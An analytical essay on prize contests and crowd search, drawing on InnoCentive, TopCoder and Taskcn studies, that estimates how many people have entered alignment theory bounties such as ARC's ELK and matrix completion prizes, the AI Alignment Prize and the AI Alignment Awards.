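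Precise criteria can also exclude a good answer to a slightly different question. Jeppesen and Lakhani argue that outsiders sometimes succeed because they see the problem differently from the firm that posted it. An outsider can win if the criteria leave the method open, but a better answer may not qualify if the criteria reflect the firm's own mistaken view of the problem.

Writing the problem statement takes expertise that entrants never have to show. Someone had to understand both immunology and programming to turn the T-cell problem into a TopCoder contest. Zwemer predicted that defining a problem clearly enough for a competition might become a more valuable skill than solving it. Kaggle had already introduced contests in which people looked at a company's data and suggested what the company should try to predict.

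In alignment theory, defining the problem may be most of the work of solving it. ARC wanted a model to report honestly what it had detected, but could not turn that into a test that a computer could apply to an entry. Anyone who produced such a test would have made progress on the problem itself. A sponsor in this position could hold an inexpensive contest for better statements of the problem before offering a prize for a solution. Jeppesen and Lakhani similarly suggest that firms could invite outsiders to help define a problem as well as solve it. The sponsor would still need someone who can recognise a good statement, and very few people may be able to do that for a new theoretical question.

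## Does it matter who enters, or only how many?

During a drug study, a firm's laboratory found a pathology that neither it nor leading toxicologists inside and outside the firm could explain. The firm posted the problem on InnoCentive, and within weeks a scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography, which uses crystals to work out the structure of proteins, solved it with methods common in her field. Lakhani and colleagues point out that she would not normally have seen a toxicology problem.

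InnoCentive's three toxicology problems drew about one submission each, so she may have been the only entrant. A hundred more toxicologists might not have helped. But she may have been less of an outsider than the story suggests. One of the problems, with a $5,000 award, concerned the significance of "paracrystalline arrays", crystal-like structures that had appeared inside mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. If that was her problem, a crystallographer was a sensible person to ask, though apparently nobody at the firm had thought of it.

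### Why an outsider might see the answer

How hard a problem is depends partly on how people picture it. Jeppesen and Lakhani borrow an example from Scott Page, who studies diversity in problem solving. In ordinary x and y coordinates, a circle of radius 3 has the equation x² + y² = 9. In polar coordinates, which use distance from the centre and an angle, it is r = 3. But the straight line x = 3 becomes more complicated in polar coordinates, where it is r = 3/cos θ. Someone who knows only one system will struggle with shapes that are simple in the other.

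People who train in the same field tend to learn to picture and attack problems in the same ways, so they may all get stuck in the same place. Someone from another field may start elsewhere. In one InnoCentive case, an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist all won awards for the same problem, finding a food-grade polymer that could carry and release another substance. Each used a different scientific mechanism that was familiar from their own work but new to the firm seeking the solution.

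Most unfamiliar approaches are useless for any given problem, so a randomly chosen outsider has very little chance. Broadcast search improves the odds by letting people decide whether they have something relevant. About 14 out of 15 people who opened an InnoCentive problem submitted nothing, and many presumably saw that their field didn't help. The success of outsiders who chose to enter therefore doesn't show that a firm would benefit from assigning its chemistry problems to physicists.

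### Variety and numbers on InnoCentive

Lakhani and colleagues tested whether variety helps by comparing 132 InnoCentive problems. When people registered, they chose their scientific interests from a list of 56. For each problem, the researchers counted how many different interests the submitters had between them. A count one standard deviation higher was associated with a 39% higher probability that the firm would accept a solution. This probably means 39 percentage points, because the underlying estimate is a tenfold increase in the odds. The number of submissions had no detectable effect of its own, and the researchers suggest variety matters more than many solutions from similar fields.

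That conclusion depends on how the researchers separated the number of submitters from the range of their interests. A larger group of submitters will usually list more distinct interests. Before the researchers accounted for interests, one standard deviation more submissions roughly tripled the odds of a solution. After they added the number of distinct interests, it still doubled the odds, a statistically significant effect. The effect disappeared only when they also added the average number of interests per submitter.

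Together, those two measures of interests contain a lot of information about how many people entered. If the submitters to a problem have 30 distinct interests between them and each listed three, there must have been at least ten submitters, but if each listed fifteen, there could have been only two. So when two problems have the same number of distinct interests, the one whose submitters listed fewer each tends to have had more submitters.

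The analysis found that problems were more likely to be solvable when submitters had few interests each but many between them. That could mean that specialists from many fields are especially useful, or partly that having more submitters helps. Even in the final version, the margin of error for the effect of the number of submissions runs from about halving the odds to about doubling them. The gap between solved and unsolved problems (16.8 submissions against 7.0) doesn't settle the question either, because an easy problem may attract both more people and more kinds of people.

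A cleaner test would send the same problem to two groups of equal size, one from a single field and one from many. The InnoCentive records contain no such experiment, so they support the view that variety helps but don't rule out that the number of entrants matters too.

### How far outside were the winners?

Jeppesen and Lakhani looked at individual entrants instead of problems. They asked entrants to rate the problem they had worked on from 1 (inside their field of expertise) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). Each step away from the entrant's field raised the chance of winning by 3.3%, or about 20% across the whole scale. Lakhani and colleagues had earlier estimated the difference between the two ends at 10%.

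The larger figure includes a correction for people choosing whether to enter. Jeppesen and Lakhani first estimated what made people submit after opening a problem, then used that to adjust their estimate of who won. The adjustment assumes that the size of the award and a requirement for laboratory work affect who enters but have no direct effect on who wins. That is doubtful, since a working chemical process is harder to produce than a written plan. The adjustment also implies that people who stayed out would have won more often than similar people who entered, which is hard to believe because most of them read the problem and gave up.

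The evidence for an outsider advantage is also statistically weak. Only 39 winners answered the survey. The unadjusted correlation between distance and winning is 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 320. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the adjusted result was no longer significant (p = 0.11).

People also judged distance for themselves, after working on the problem. A winner might call a problem distant out of pride, or close because the answer now seemed obvious. Only one measure didn't depend on hindsight, which was whether the person had chosen the problem's discipline as an interest at registration. It had no detectable relation to winning.

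Few entrants were complete outsiders. The average rating was 2.9, which falls between the inside end of the scale and the boundary of the entrant's field, but closer to the boundary. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn that the advantage might reverse at greater distances, because people who felt very far from a problem may never have entered. The New York Academy of Sciences' *How an Innovation Challenge Advances Scientific Research* nevertheless says that winners are most likely to come from "six disciplines removed", which the InnoCentive studies do not show. The claim may come from the rating scale, which has six steps between its ends.

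Entrants were rarely amateurs. Of those surveyed, 65% had doctorates and another 19% had some other advanced degree. In both studies, people who listed fewer scientific interests were somewhat more likely to win, though neither result is strong. The outsider worth attracting therefore seems to be a specialist from another field whose method works on the problem, rather than a generalist.

Firms also mostly posted problems that their own scientists had failed to solve. Somebody had usually tried the standard methods already, so another person with the same training had less to add than usual. The firms may even have preferred answers unlike their own failed attempts. An outsider advantage on these problems may not extend to a new question that specialists have barely looked at.

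A later study of 230 solutions from the same platform, *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive-Search Processes, and Creativity* (Acar and van den Ende, 2016), suggests that the advantage depends on how people work. Among people who kept their search narrow, those further from the field were more creative. People close to the field did better when they drew on a wide range of knowledge and put in a lot of effort.

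This is only a partial replication. According to Pacific Standard's *How to Win a Science Contest*, the researchers again relied on self-reported expertise, and they measured creativity by each person's odds of winning. But the pattern makes sense, because an outsider already has something unusual to offer and may need only to apply it properly, while an insider has to go looking for it.

### Did women do better?

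Jeppesen and Lakhani also expected women to win more often. They reasoned that science has often excluded women from its inner circles, so women may be less attached to a field's usual assumptions. After the same correction for who entered, they estimated that being a woman raised an entrant's chance of winning by 23.4%.

Other explanations fit equally well, as Jeppesen and Lakhani acknowledge. Women made up 15.6% of the people who opened a problem but 11.4% of those who submitted, so they may have entered only when they were confident of a good answer. Talented women may also have had more reason to enter than equally talented men who already had good research jobs. The firms judged entries without knowing who had submitted them, which removed one disadvantage that women may have faced elsewhere.

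The 23.4% is unreliable because only seven winning women answered the survey it comes from. The researchers also inferred the gender of almost all entrants from their names, so the survey result can be compared with the figures for all 993.

| | Women who won | Men who won |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants who answered the survey | 7 of 32 (22%) | 32 of 288 (11%) |
| All entrants | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 50 of 880 (5.7%) |

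In the survey, women won twice as often as men. Among all entrants, the gap in win rates is 2.3 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Winning women were a little more likely than winning men to answer the survey, and losing women were a little less likely than losing men. Jeppesen and Lakhani checked for this and found no significant bias, but with nine female winners in total, they could easily have missed one. The data support little beyond the conclusion that women did at least as well as men on InnoCentive.

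### More rivals on TopCoder

On TopCoder, several groups of programmers work on the same problem at the same time, so researchers can separate the effect of more entrants from the effect of an easier or more attractive problem, which they can't do with InnoCentive's records. Boudreau and colleagues used this to weigh the parallel-path effect against the effort lost when people face more rivals.

TopCoder divided the entrants to each event into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly against others in the same room. They had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a computer scored their programs for correctness and speed. Nearly all the rooms held 15 to 20 people. Room sizes varied partly because the total rarely divided evenly and partly because some people signed up but never appeared, so the variation had little to do with the problems.

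About half the problems belonged to a single field, such as geometry or sorting, and usually had a standard solution method. The others combined several fields. For one, competitors had to calculate the chance that a three-person basketball team would score, which took geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened that problem, 66 submitted a program and 47 got it right. One competitor wrote afterwards that almost everybody had solved it differently.

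| Change in score with one more rival | Average in the room | Best in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Problems in one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems in several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Going from 15 to 20 competitors lowered the average score, which was about 283, by roughly 8%. The best score hardly changed overall, because the extra attempts made up for most of the lost effort. As rivals joined, the best score fell on problems in one field but rose on problems that combined several fields.

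Boudreau and colleagues conclude that sponsors should open a contest to everyone only when the problem is highly uncertain. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the 2.2-point rise in the best result on highly uncertain problems may not be, since a rough calculation from the published figures gives it a standard error of about 1.9. It is safer to say that extra rivals did not worsen the best result on these problems than that they improved it.

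The effect of each added rival on the best score was 7.7 points more favourable for problems that spanned several fields, but the effect on the average score was also 5.8 points more favourable. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from competitors being less discouraged, perhaps because nobody could tell who was going to win. More varied attempts added the rest, about two points per rival.

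All these competitors were skilled programmers, so the study shows what happens when more people of a similar kind join. It didn't directly test the effect of adding someone from another field, such as a biologist. The contests were also short, and the competitors had already turned up. A crowd might deter someone who is still deciding whether to spend a month on a proof.

More participants can also have drawbacks that a score doesn't measure. Bettiga and Lamberti (2019), in *Crowd Size and Crowdsourcing Performances in Online Ideation Contests*, studied 106 products from a site where the public suggests inventions and helps develop them. They estimate that products with twice as many contributors were about nine percentage points more likely to have a patent application, but took 31% longer to develop and had half the sales. The contributors worked together, so these weren't independent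 attempts, and slow projects may have had more time to collect contributors.

### How the ablest respond to rivals

An average response to competition can hide opposite reactions among contestants. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) examined how people of different ability responded to competition in 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes. The site had randomly assigned the 2,775 contestants to rooms and rated each on past results.

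In an all-pay model, people know their own ability but not exactly how good their rivals are. The weakest competitors have almost no chance of winning, so one more rival makes little difference to them. People in the middle already face many close rivals, and adding another makes extra effort less worthwhile. The most able can usually win without working as hard as they can. A new rival is unlikely to be as good as they are but makes it riskier to relax, so they work harder.

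When a room had 19 competitors instead of 17, the weakest scored about as well as before, those in the middle scored worse and the very best scored better. About 95% of the observations came from people below the skill level at which extra rivals began to help.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti then simulated larger changes. Increasing a room from 14 to 25 people lowered the average score by 41 points and raised the maximum by 386. The maximum appears to be the score of someone at the very top of the skill scale. Most rooms have nobody that good, which may be why the best score in actual rooms barely moved in the earlier study. No room in the data held more than 20 people, so part of the simulated range is extrapolated.

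A sponsor who already expects a leading expert to enter might therefore gain from letting others enter too, even if none of them wins. But the effect depends on the expert knowing about these rivals. TopCoder shows contestants the ratings of everyone in their room, whereas an InnoCentive entrant doesn't know who else, if anyone, is working on a problem.

The ability of the extra rivals also matters. Adding people of ordinary ability makes the leader try harder, but adding a visibly stronger competitor can drive good people away, as the planted translations did on Taskcn. In another simulation, splitting competitors into four divisions by skill raised the score at the very top by about 1,500 points, because the best then faced one another. People at the bottom of a new division did worse.

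### Ten varied entrants or a hundred similar ones

More entrants help a sponsor only if some of them might succeed where the others fail. Suppose everyone trained in a field would attack a problem the same way, and there is a 20% chance that this approach can work. If it can, each person who tries it has a 30% chance of succeeding. One entrant then has a 6% chance of solving the problem (0.2 × 0.3).

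If n people all try the same approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ). This cannot exceed 20%, because nobody succeeds if the approach is wrong. If each person tries a different approach that is just as promising, the chance is 1 − 0.94ⁿ, which approaches 100% as n grows.

| Entrants | All try the same approach | Each tries a different approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
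| 3 | 13% | 17% |
| 10 | 19% | 46% |
| 100 | 20% | 99.8% |

Few problems have a hundred promising approaches, so the last figure is unrealistic. But ten varied entrants are more than twice as likely to produce a solution as a hundred similar ones, and the sponsor has a tenth as many entries to read.

Outsiders will usually have a worse chance than this, since most of what they know is irrelevant. Ten outsiders still match the hundred specialists if each has a 2.2% chance of success, about a third of a single specialist's. Below 2.2%, the hundred specialists are the better choice.

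The hundred are also much more likely to succeed when the approach is known to work and the difficulty is in carrying it out. If every entrant, whatever their background, has an independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 87% with a hundred entrants and 18% with ten. Searching a huge number of cases for a counterexample might be like this, if people don't all search the same ones.

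A sponsor rarely knows these probabilities but can learn something about them from earlier failures. If ten specialists have tried the usual approach and failed, the chance that it can work drops from 20% to 0.7%, and an eleventh specialist has only a 0.2% chance of success. An outsider with a 2.2% chance is then about ten times as valuable. Most firms that came to InnoCentive were in roughly this position. On a question nobody has tried, the first specialist is nearly three times as valuable as the outsider, and the case for variety grows only as specialists fail.

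## How many people have entered alignment theory bounties?

The alignment prizes in the table below for which a count exists drew between 10 entries and 311 entrants, with a median of about 40. "Missing" means that the published results do not give the figure.

| Prize | Question | Offered | Paid | Entries | People | Awards | Full solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1, Nov–Dec 2017 | Any new idea about alignment | $5,000 | $15,000 | Over 40 | Missing | 6 | No set problem |
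| Round 2, Jan–Apr 2018 | Same | $10,000 | $15,000 | 37 | Missing | 5 | No set problem |
| Round 3, Apr–June 2018 | Same | $10,000 | $10,000 | Missing | 12 | 2 | No set problem |
| Round 4, July–Dec 2018 | Same | $10,000 | $20,000 | 10 | Missing | 4 | No set problem |
| ARC, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Jan–Feb 2022 | How to make a model report what it has detected | $5,000–$50,000 per proposal | $274,000 | 197 | Missing (25 by mid-January) | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions | No |
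| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | How to prevent wrongly learned goals, and how to make an AI accept shutdown | Up to $100,000 per entry | $66,000 | 118 | Missing | 7 prizes, 5 honourable mentions | No |
| ARC, matrix completion, 2023 | Two questions about filling gaps in a matrix | $5,000 each | $1,500 | Missing | Missing | 3 partial prizes | No |
| ARC and AIcrowd, White-Box Challenge, Phase 1, summer 2026 | How to predict a neural network's average output | $50,000 | Missing | At least 1,405 | 311 | Missing | Scored on accuracy |
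| Phase 2, closed Oct 2026 | Same, with a wider network | $100,000 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Scored on accuracy |

### Why entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* that the first round of the AI Alignment Prize drew over 40 entries, far more than they had hoped for. They tripled the prize money. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organised the prize, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded it. Entrants could choose their own problem, and the prize rewarded technical, philosophical and strategic ideas posted publicly during each round. Anyone with a suitable blog post only had to send in a link.

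The second round drew 37 entries, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) again paid out more than they had planned. That summer, they announced that the third had drawn only 12 participants (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). The fourth drew 10 entries, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) closed the prize in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*. LessWrong, the online forum that hosted the announcements, gives the total paid as $50,000, but the amounts it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000.

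Part of the fall may come from a change in what the organisers counted. The first two figures are entries, the third is people, and in the fourth round each person could enter only once. For this to explain the whole drop from 37 to 12, entrants in the second round would have had to average about three entries each. That seems unlikely, because the organisers accepted four posts from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant as a single entry.

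The first round lasted two months. The organisers suspected that the third, at two and a half months, had been too short, so they allowed five and a half months for the fourth, but it drew even fewer entries.

Less money can't explain the fall either, since the guaranteed prize pool doubled after the first round and then stayed the same. With fewer people sharing it, the average payment per entry rose from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the fourth. In the comments on the final announcement, one person argued that having fewer rivals should make entering more attractive, so the number of entries should level off. An organiser replied that nobody would do good work just for a chance at $5,000. The organiser thought prestige attracted people more, and that each drop in entries led to another because a prize with few entries had less prestige.

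Slepnev thought the first rounds had attracted many people because the prize was new. He considered offering ten times as much money but expected that to bring in mostly bad entries.

Commenters mentioned discouragement more often. One guessed that about 30 people had tried early on and given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were, and said the same thing had discouraged them in the second round. Another stopped paying attention to the prize because most winners seemed to be established people who would have done the work anyway. A third suspected that newcomers didn't want to compete with professional researchers who already had funding.

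The list of winners gives these complaints some support. The organisers made 17 awards over the four rounds, and three people (Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner) won or shared eight of them. But Turner was a newcomer who wrote his first winning posts in his spare time while he was a student researching molecule design.

The early rounds may also have used up a stock of half-finished work. Garrabrant said his winning post from the first round had been in his drafts for months, about a fifth written, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. Once people had sent in their old drafts, they had to start something new to enter again, and the time that took varied a lot. Turner spent about 13 hours on one of his two winning posts in the third round, and five to ten hours a week over a few months on the other. A commenter who worked on the LessWrong site had not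 entered because a winning entry would have taken about a month.

These explanations could all be partly right, and four data points are too few to tell them apart. The organisers could have learned more by asking the people who entered only once why they didn't return.

### Two contests with more than a hundred entries

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) ELK contest asked for ways to train a model to report honestly what it has detected. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022), 25 people had sent in 30 distinct proposals by mid-January, and eight of them received a total of $70,000. ARC would have paid Holden Karnofsky another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board.

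By the deadline in mid-February, the Alignment Research Center had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000, and the problem remained unsolved.

About five out of six proposals arrived in the last month. ARC announced the first winners during that month, and news that a third of the early entrants had won money may have persuaded others to enter. But many people enter contests just before the deadline, so the timing alone does not show that the announcement had an effect.

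ARC put unusual effort into helping people enter. It invited even basic questions and offered to tell anyone who sent a rough outline whether the idea might qualify. The contest was partly meant to pay people for understanding the problem well enough to start contributing, even if ARC had already thought of their idea. But the contest could get harder as it went on, because if several people proposed something similar, ARC might publish a counterexample that every later proposal also had to handle.

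The later proposals earned less on average. The first 30 averaged about $2,300, and if ARC's final total includes those awards, the other 167 averaged about $1,200. Later entrants may have had weaker ideas, or the extra counterexamples may have ruled out more of their proposals.

ARC did not say how many people sent the 197 proposals. If they averaged 1.2 proposals each, as the early entrants did, about 164 people entered. The number would be lower if people who had already entered sent more proposals near the deadline.

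The AI Alignment Awards, which ran from late 2022 into 2023, offered prizes for work on two problems. One was how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The other was the shutdown problem, how to design a system that shuts down when told to, neither resists nor seeks shutdown, and still does useful work. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave $75,000 towards the shutdown contest.

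*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022) offered prizes of up to $100,000 but said most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. Entrants needed no experience in AI safety and could start with a 500-word summary. The organisers would often ask for a longer version of promising summaries, so people could find out whether an idea was worth developing before they spent weeks on it.

*Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) lists 118 submissions. Seven won between $5,000 and $16,000, and five received honourable mentions of $1,000, so about one in ten won money. Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for two theorems about the shutdown problem and a proposed way around them. He described his training method as speculative and expected to find more flaws in it. A four-person team won a prize for using language models to write tests of other models, which is closer to an experiment than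 to theory.

### When the question is precise

Of the prizes in the table, ARC's matrix completion prize most resembles a classic mathematical bounty, because someone could work on it without knowing anything about AI. A matrix is a grid of numbers. ARC's questions concerned matrices M that are symmetric and positive semidefinite, which means that vᵀMv is at least zero for every list of numbers v.

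Tables of correlations have this property, which restricts what can go in their gaps. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. If the table gives it as 0.5, nobody can make the table valid by filling in the gaps. Such conflicts are much harder to find in a table with thousands of rows and most of the entries missing.

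*Prizes for matrix completion problems* (2023) offered $5,000 for each of two questions:

1. Given m entries of a matrix with n rows, including the diagonal, can a computer tell whether any way of filling the gaps makes it positive semidefinite, in a time roughly proportional to n × m?
2. Given a matrix A and m chosen positions in the product AAᵀ, can a computer find a positive semidefinite matrix that matches AAᵀ in those positions, also in a time roughly proportional to n × m?

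The speed requirement makes these questions hard. In the second, AAᵀ itself would be a correct answer, but computing it in full takes too long. For 1,000 rows and 10,000 chosen entries, n × m is 10 million steps, while textbook matrix multiplication takes about a billion. ARC would also pay for a proof that no method could be fast enough, even if the proof relied on an assumption other researchers had already published.

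ARC expected few wrong answers and said it might raise its standard if it received more than five. In the public discussion, people suggested at least six approaches. One person argued that the first question was very likely intractable, then withdrew the argument. Before the deadline, ARC said it no longer expected new submissions to win and advised people not to start.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not publish the total number of submissions to its matrix completion prize. *Matrix completion prize results* (2023) mentions "a number of submissions we considered useful" but no complete solution. Four people shared three partial prizes of $500 each. ARC concluded that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution.

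The White-Box Estimation Challenge also has a precise question, but a computer scores the answers and gives credit for partial success. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), entrants write a program that receives the weights of a randomly generated neural network (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) and predicts the average output of each neuron in the last layer. A program can estimate these averages by running the network on random inputs, but each extra digit of accuracy takes about a hundred times as many runs, and the rules limit each program's computation. ARC hopes that better methods will eventually help people find rare, dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

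The first phase had 311 entrants, according to *Predicting a network without running* (2026) by jamesrahenry, who came 133rd. Some of the 311 were probably teams. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026) mentions that one participant looked through 1,405 graded submissions, more than four per entrant. Teams could submit up to 50 programs a day, and some apparently used hundreds of attempts to learn the quirks of the networks in the public test. The second phase lowered the limit to 10 a day, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), so submissions could fall even if more people took part.

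Most of these submissions don't qualify as theory bounty entries if an entry has to be a written argument. By jamesrahenry's count, 20 participants published their findings, so the contest drew 311 entrants if the sponsor wanted working programs, or 20 if it wanted explanations. The prizes for accuracy gave the others a reason to keep their methods secret, though a separate $10,000 prize rewarded the best contribution to the algorithms and AIcrowd offered awards of $500 to $5,000 for helping the community. AIcrowd had not yet decided the first phase's awards when it opened the second.

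### Failures that nobody reports

The published counts probably overstate how many entries a typical alignment bounty attracts, because a sponsor who receives three weak entries has little reason to announce the number. If there were five unreported bounties with fewer than ten entries each, including them would lower the median from 40 to 11.

Entries to the smallest bounties are the most likely to go uncounted. Individual theorists sometimes offer a reward for answering a single mathematical question, as John Wentworth and David Lorell have done. The table has no entry counts for these bounties, but people may still have entered. Such a bounty may be a single forum post, answered in comments or private messages, and often only the sponsor could say how many people tried.

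Closing an unpopular prize has a similar effect on the record. The AI Alignment Prize ended after a round with ten entries, and the organiser who suggested closing it said that a project without growth wasn't fun to work on. Later rounds might have drawn fewer entries, but they never took place. Mowshowitz promised to write up within a month what he had learned. Commenters reminded him several times, and one later looked for the article but could not find it.

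The organisers also declined to publish a list of all the entries, because they wanted to draw attention only to the winners. This may have spared some losing entrants embarrassment, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how many of the first 40 entries were serious attempts.

A count of entrants understates how many people a bounty prompted to work, because some work is never entered. One person told the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize that they had missed the fourth deadline and had been hoping to enter the next round. Another had considered writing more for the prize but decided against it. After ARC's matrix prize had closed, someone who thought they were making progress asked whether it was still open.

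### How many people could have entered?

The number of people who could have entered depends on what counts as an entry. Almost anyone can write 500 words about the shutdown problem, but few can write something a sponsor would pay for.

The overlap between winners of the AI Alignment Prize's first two rounds gives a rough estimate of the second group's size. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing the animals from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. Six people won in each round, counting both co-authors of a joint paper, and two people won in both. If the winners were random draws from one fixed group, that group had about 18 members (6 × 6 ÷ 2).

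Over all four rounds, 14 different people won. The number able to produce a winning entry was probably higher, because the strongest people win repeatedly, which makes the group look smaller than it is. In 2018 there could have been a few dozen such people, or more if most of them never entered.

The number of people who entered these contests is a minimum for the wider group who were able to enter. ELK drew about 164 people if the early ratio of proposals to people held. The AI Alignment Awards drew at most 118 entrants or teams. Depending on how many of them had also entered ELK, between about 160 and 280 people or teams entered at least one of the two contests. That is at least four times as many as entered any round of the AI Alignment Prize, though the field may have grown since then and the later sponsors offered far more money.

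An essay contest drew a similar number. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions for prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. The essays were about the risks of advanced AI, not mathematical questions, so some entrants could not have competed for a proof bounty.

A count of full-time alignment researchers would not give the right number either. It would leave out students such as Turner, and at least three winners in the first two rounds of the AI Alignment Prize had no affiliation. It would also include people who run experiments and have no interest in theory. The people best prepared for the matrix questions were mathematicians and computer scientists, most of whom it would miss.

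Grant applications are a better guide to how many people would do alignment research if someone paid them. The UK AI Security Institute, which funds such research through its Alignment Project, points to the scale and breadth of the first-round applications. Estimating that number would require counting the individual applicants and separating those proposing theory from those proposing experiments. Even then, the count would be an upper limit on entrants for most bounties, because many people who apply for a grant to work on their own question would not work unpaid on someone else's for a chance at $5,000.

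Many people who could enter a contest also never hear about it. When the AI Alignment Awards announced their winners, one reader said they had not known about the competition and asked when the next one would be.

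## Does the contest evidence predict those numbers?

The final round of the AI Alignment Prize drew ten entries, about as many as an average InnoCentive challenge. InnoCentive had a mailing list of up to 80,000 people and offered about $30,000 per problem, three times what the AI Alignment Prize promised. Ten entries is therefore an ordinary result for a contest that asks for skilled work. Every other alignment prize with a published count drew more.

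Taskcn's records also suggest that small numbers are normal when entrants have to do the work themselves. Before their experiment, Liu and colleagues collected the site's tasks from 2006 to March 2009. Translation tasks had a median of 42 submissions and programming tasks only 6, although the median reward was 100 yuan for both. The researchers suggest that translation drew more submissions because people could submit the output of translation software.

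A commenter on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* made a similar argument. They thought the last two rounds looked like a reasonable steady state for a prize with so little money and prestige, and that the first two had perhaps raised expectations too high.

### Entries per person and per dollar

InnoCentive received one entry for roughly every 8,000 registered members, and one for every 24 people who opened a problem. The alignment sponsors didn't publish a count of readers, so we can only compare their entrants with the number of people who could have entered. If 40 people were able to write a winning entry in 2018, the ten entrants in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize equalled a quarter of that number.

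That comparison makes the alignment prize look better than it should, because most of InnoCentive's 80,000 members could not have solved any given problem either. A fairer comparison would count only the chemists on the list who could have made a particular compound, but nobody knows how many there were. Still, nothing here suggests that people who could do alignment theory were unusually reluctant to enter.

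The next table compares what sponsors paid for each entry, whether or not it won.

| Contest | Entries | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnoCentive, 166 challenges | About 1,640 | About $1.45 million | $890 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | 40 | $15,000 | $375 |
| Round 2 | 37 | $15,000 | $405 |
| Round 3 | 12 people | $10,000 | $833 |
| Round 4 | 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| ARC's ELK prize | 197 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
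| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | $66,000 | $559 |

By this measure, ELK and the last round of the AI Alignment Prize were more expensive than InnoCentive, and the others were cheaper. But entrants decide based on what a sponsor offers, not what it ends up paying. InnoCentive's firms offered about $3,000 for each entry they received and paid less than a third of that, because they rejected every entry in seven out of ten challenges. The AI Alignment Prize offered $1,000 per entry in its last round and $125 in its first, when Mowshowitz and colleagues had planned to pay only $5,000 in total. Even the last round, its worst, drew three times as many entries per dollar offered as InnoCentive.

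"Thin" is therefore a poor description of the alignment contests with published counts. It may suit the small bounties that nobody counted.

### Five predictions

The contest research predicts, first, that entries respond only weakly to prize size. The elasticities in the earlier studies imply that doubling a prize brings 15% to 50% more entries. The AI Alignment Prize doubled its guaranteed pool after the first round, which should have raised entries from 40 to between 46 and 60, but it received 37. Entries then fell by more than two thirds while the pool stayed the same, so something other than money had a much larger effect on the number of entries.

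The later contests also fit a weak response to prize money. The AI Alignment Awards offered up to twice ELK's top prize and drew 40% fewer entries. The essay contest that Schukraft describes had two first prizes of $50,000 and drew 135 entries. But these contests asked for different things, and those differences could hide a strong response to money. The prediction passes this test, but the test is weak because almost any result would have been consistent with it.

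The second prediction is that only a small share of readers will submit anything. We can't test this without a count of readers. At InnoCentive's rate, the roughly 164 people who may have entered ELK would have come from about 4,000 readers. That is plausible for a widely shared forum post, but opening a post takes less commitment than opening an InnoCentive problem, which required people to accept legal terms first. Sponsors could settle this by publishing how many people opened the rules.

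The third prediction is that written problems attract more entries than laboratory problems. On InnoCentive, readers were about twice as likely to submit to a written problem. If both kinds had equal numbers of readers, written problems would have averaged about 14 submissions and laboratory problems about 7. Most of the alignment prizes asked for written work and drew between 10 and 197 entries, which is in the predicted direction. The White-Box Estimation Challenge drew 311 entrants even though it required a working program. It is only a partial exception, because entrants needed a computer rather than a laboratory and could see from a score whether their program worked.

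The fourth prediction, that an unclear acceptance standard should keep people away, fits the contest evidence poorly. ARC warned that its ELK rules were not fully precise and later acknowledged that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, yet it received 197 proposals. The AI Alignment Prize had an even vaguer standard, but it was equally vague when 40 people entered and when ten did, so vagueness doesn't explain the difference in turnout.

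A standard can be unclear without being high, and unclear standards may have the opposite effect on entry from high ones. In Liu and colleagues' model, a higher standard discourages weaker entrants. ELK's standard was fairly low, and ARC's replies to rough outlines ranged from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify". Entrants could therefore learn the standard after a few hours' work, even though the rules didn't spell it out. The matrix completion prize had a clear but very high standard, and the number of entries it received is unknown.

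Fifth, a series of contests should lose entrants from one round to the next. In the experiment by Hofstetter and colleagues, 37% to 50% of people came back for a second contest. If the AI Alignment Prize had kept the same share each time and attracted nobody new, its 40 entries would have become 15 to 20 in the second round, 5 to 10 in the third and 2 to 5 in the fourth. It actually received 37, 12 and 10. Entries declined as predicted, but the timing was different, because almost the whole fall came between the second and third rounds.

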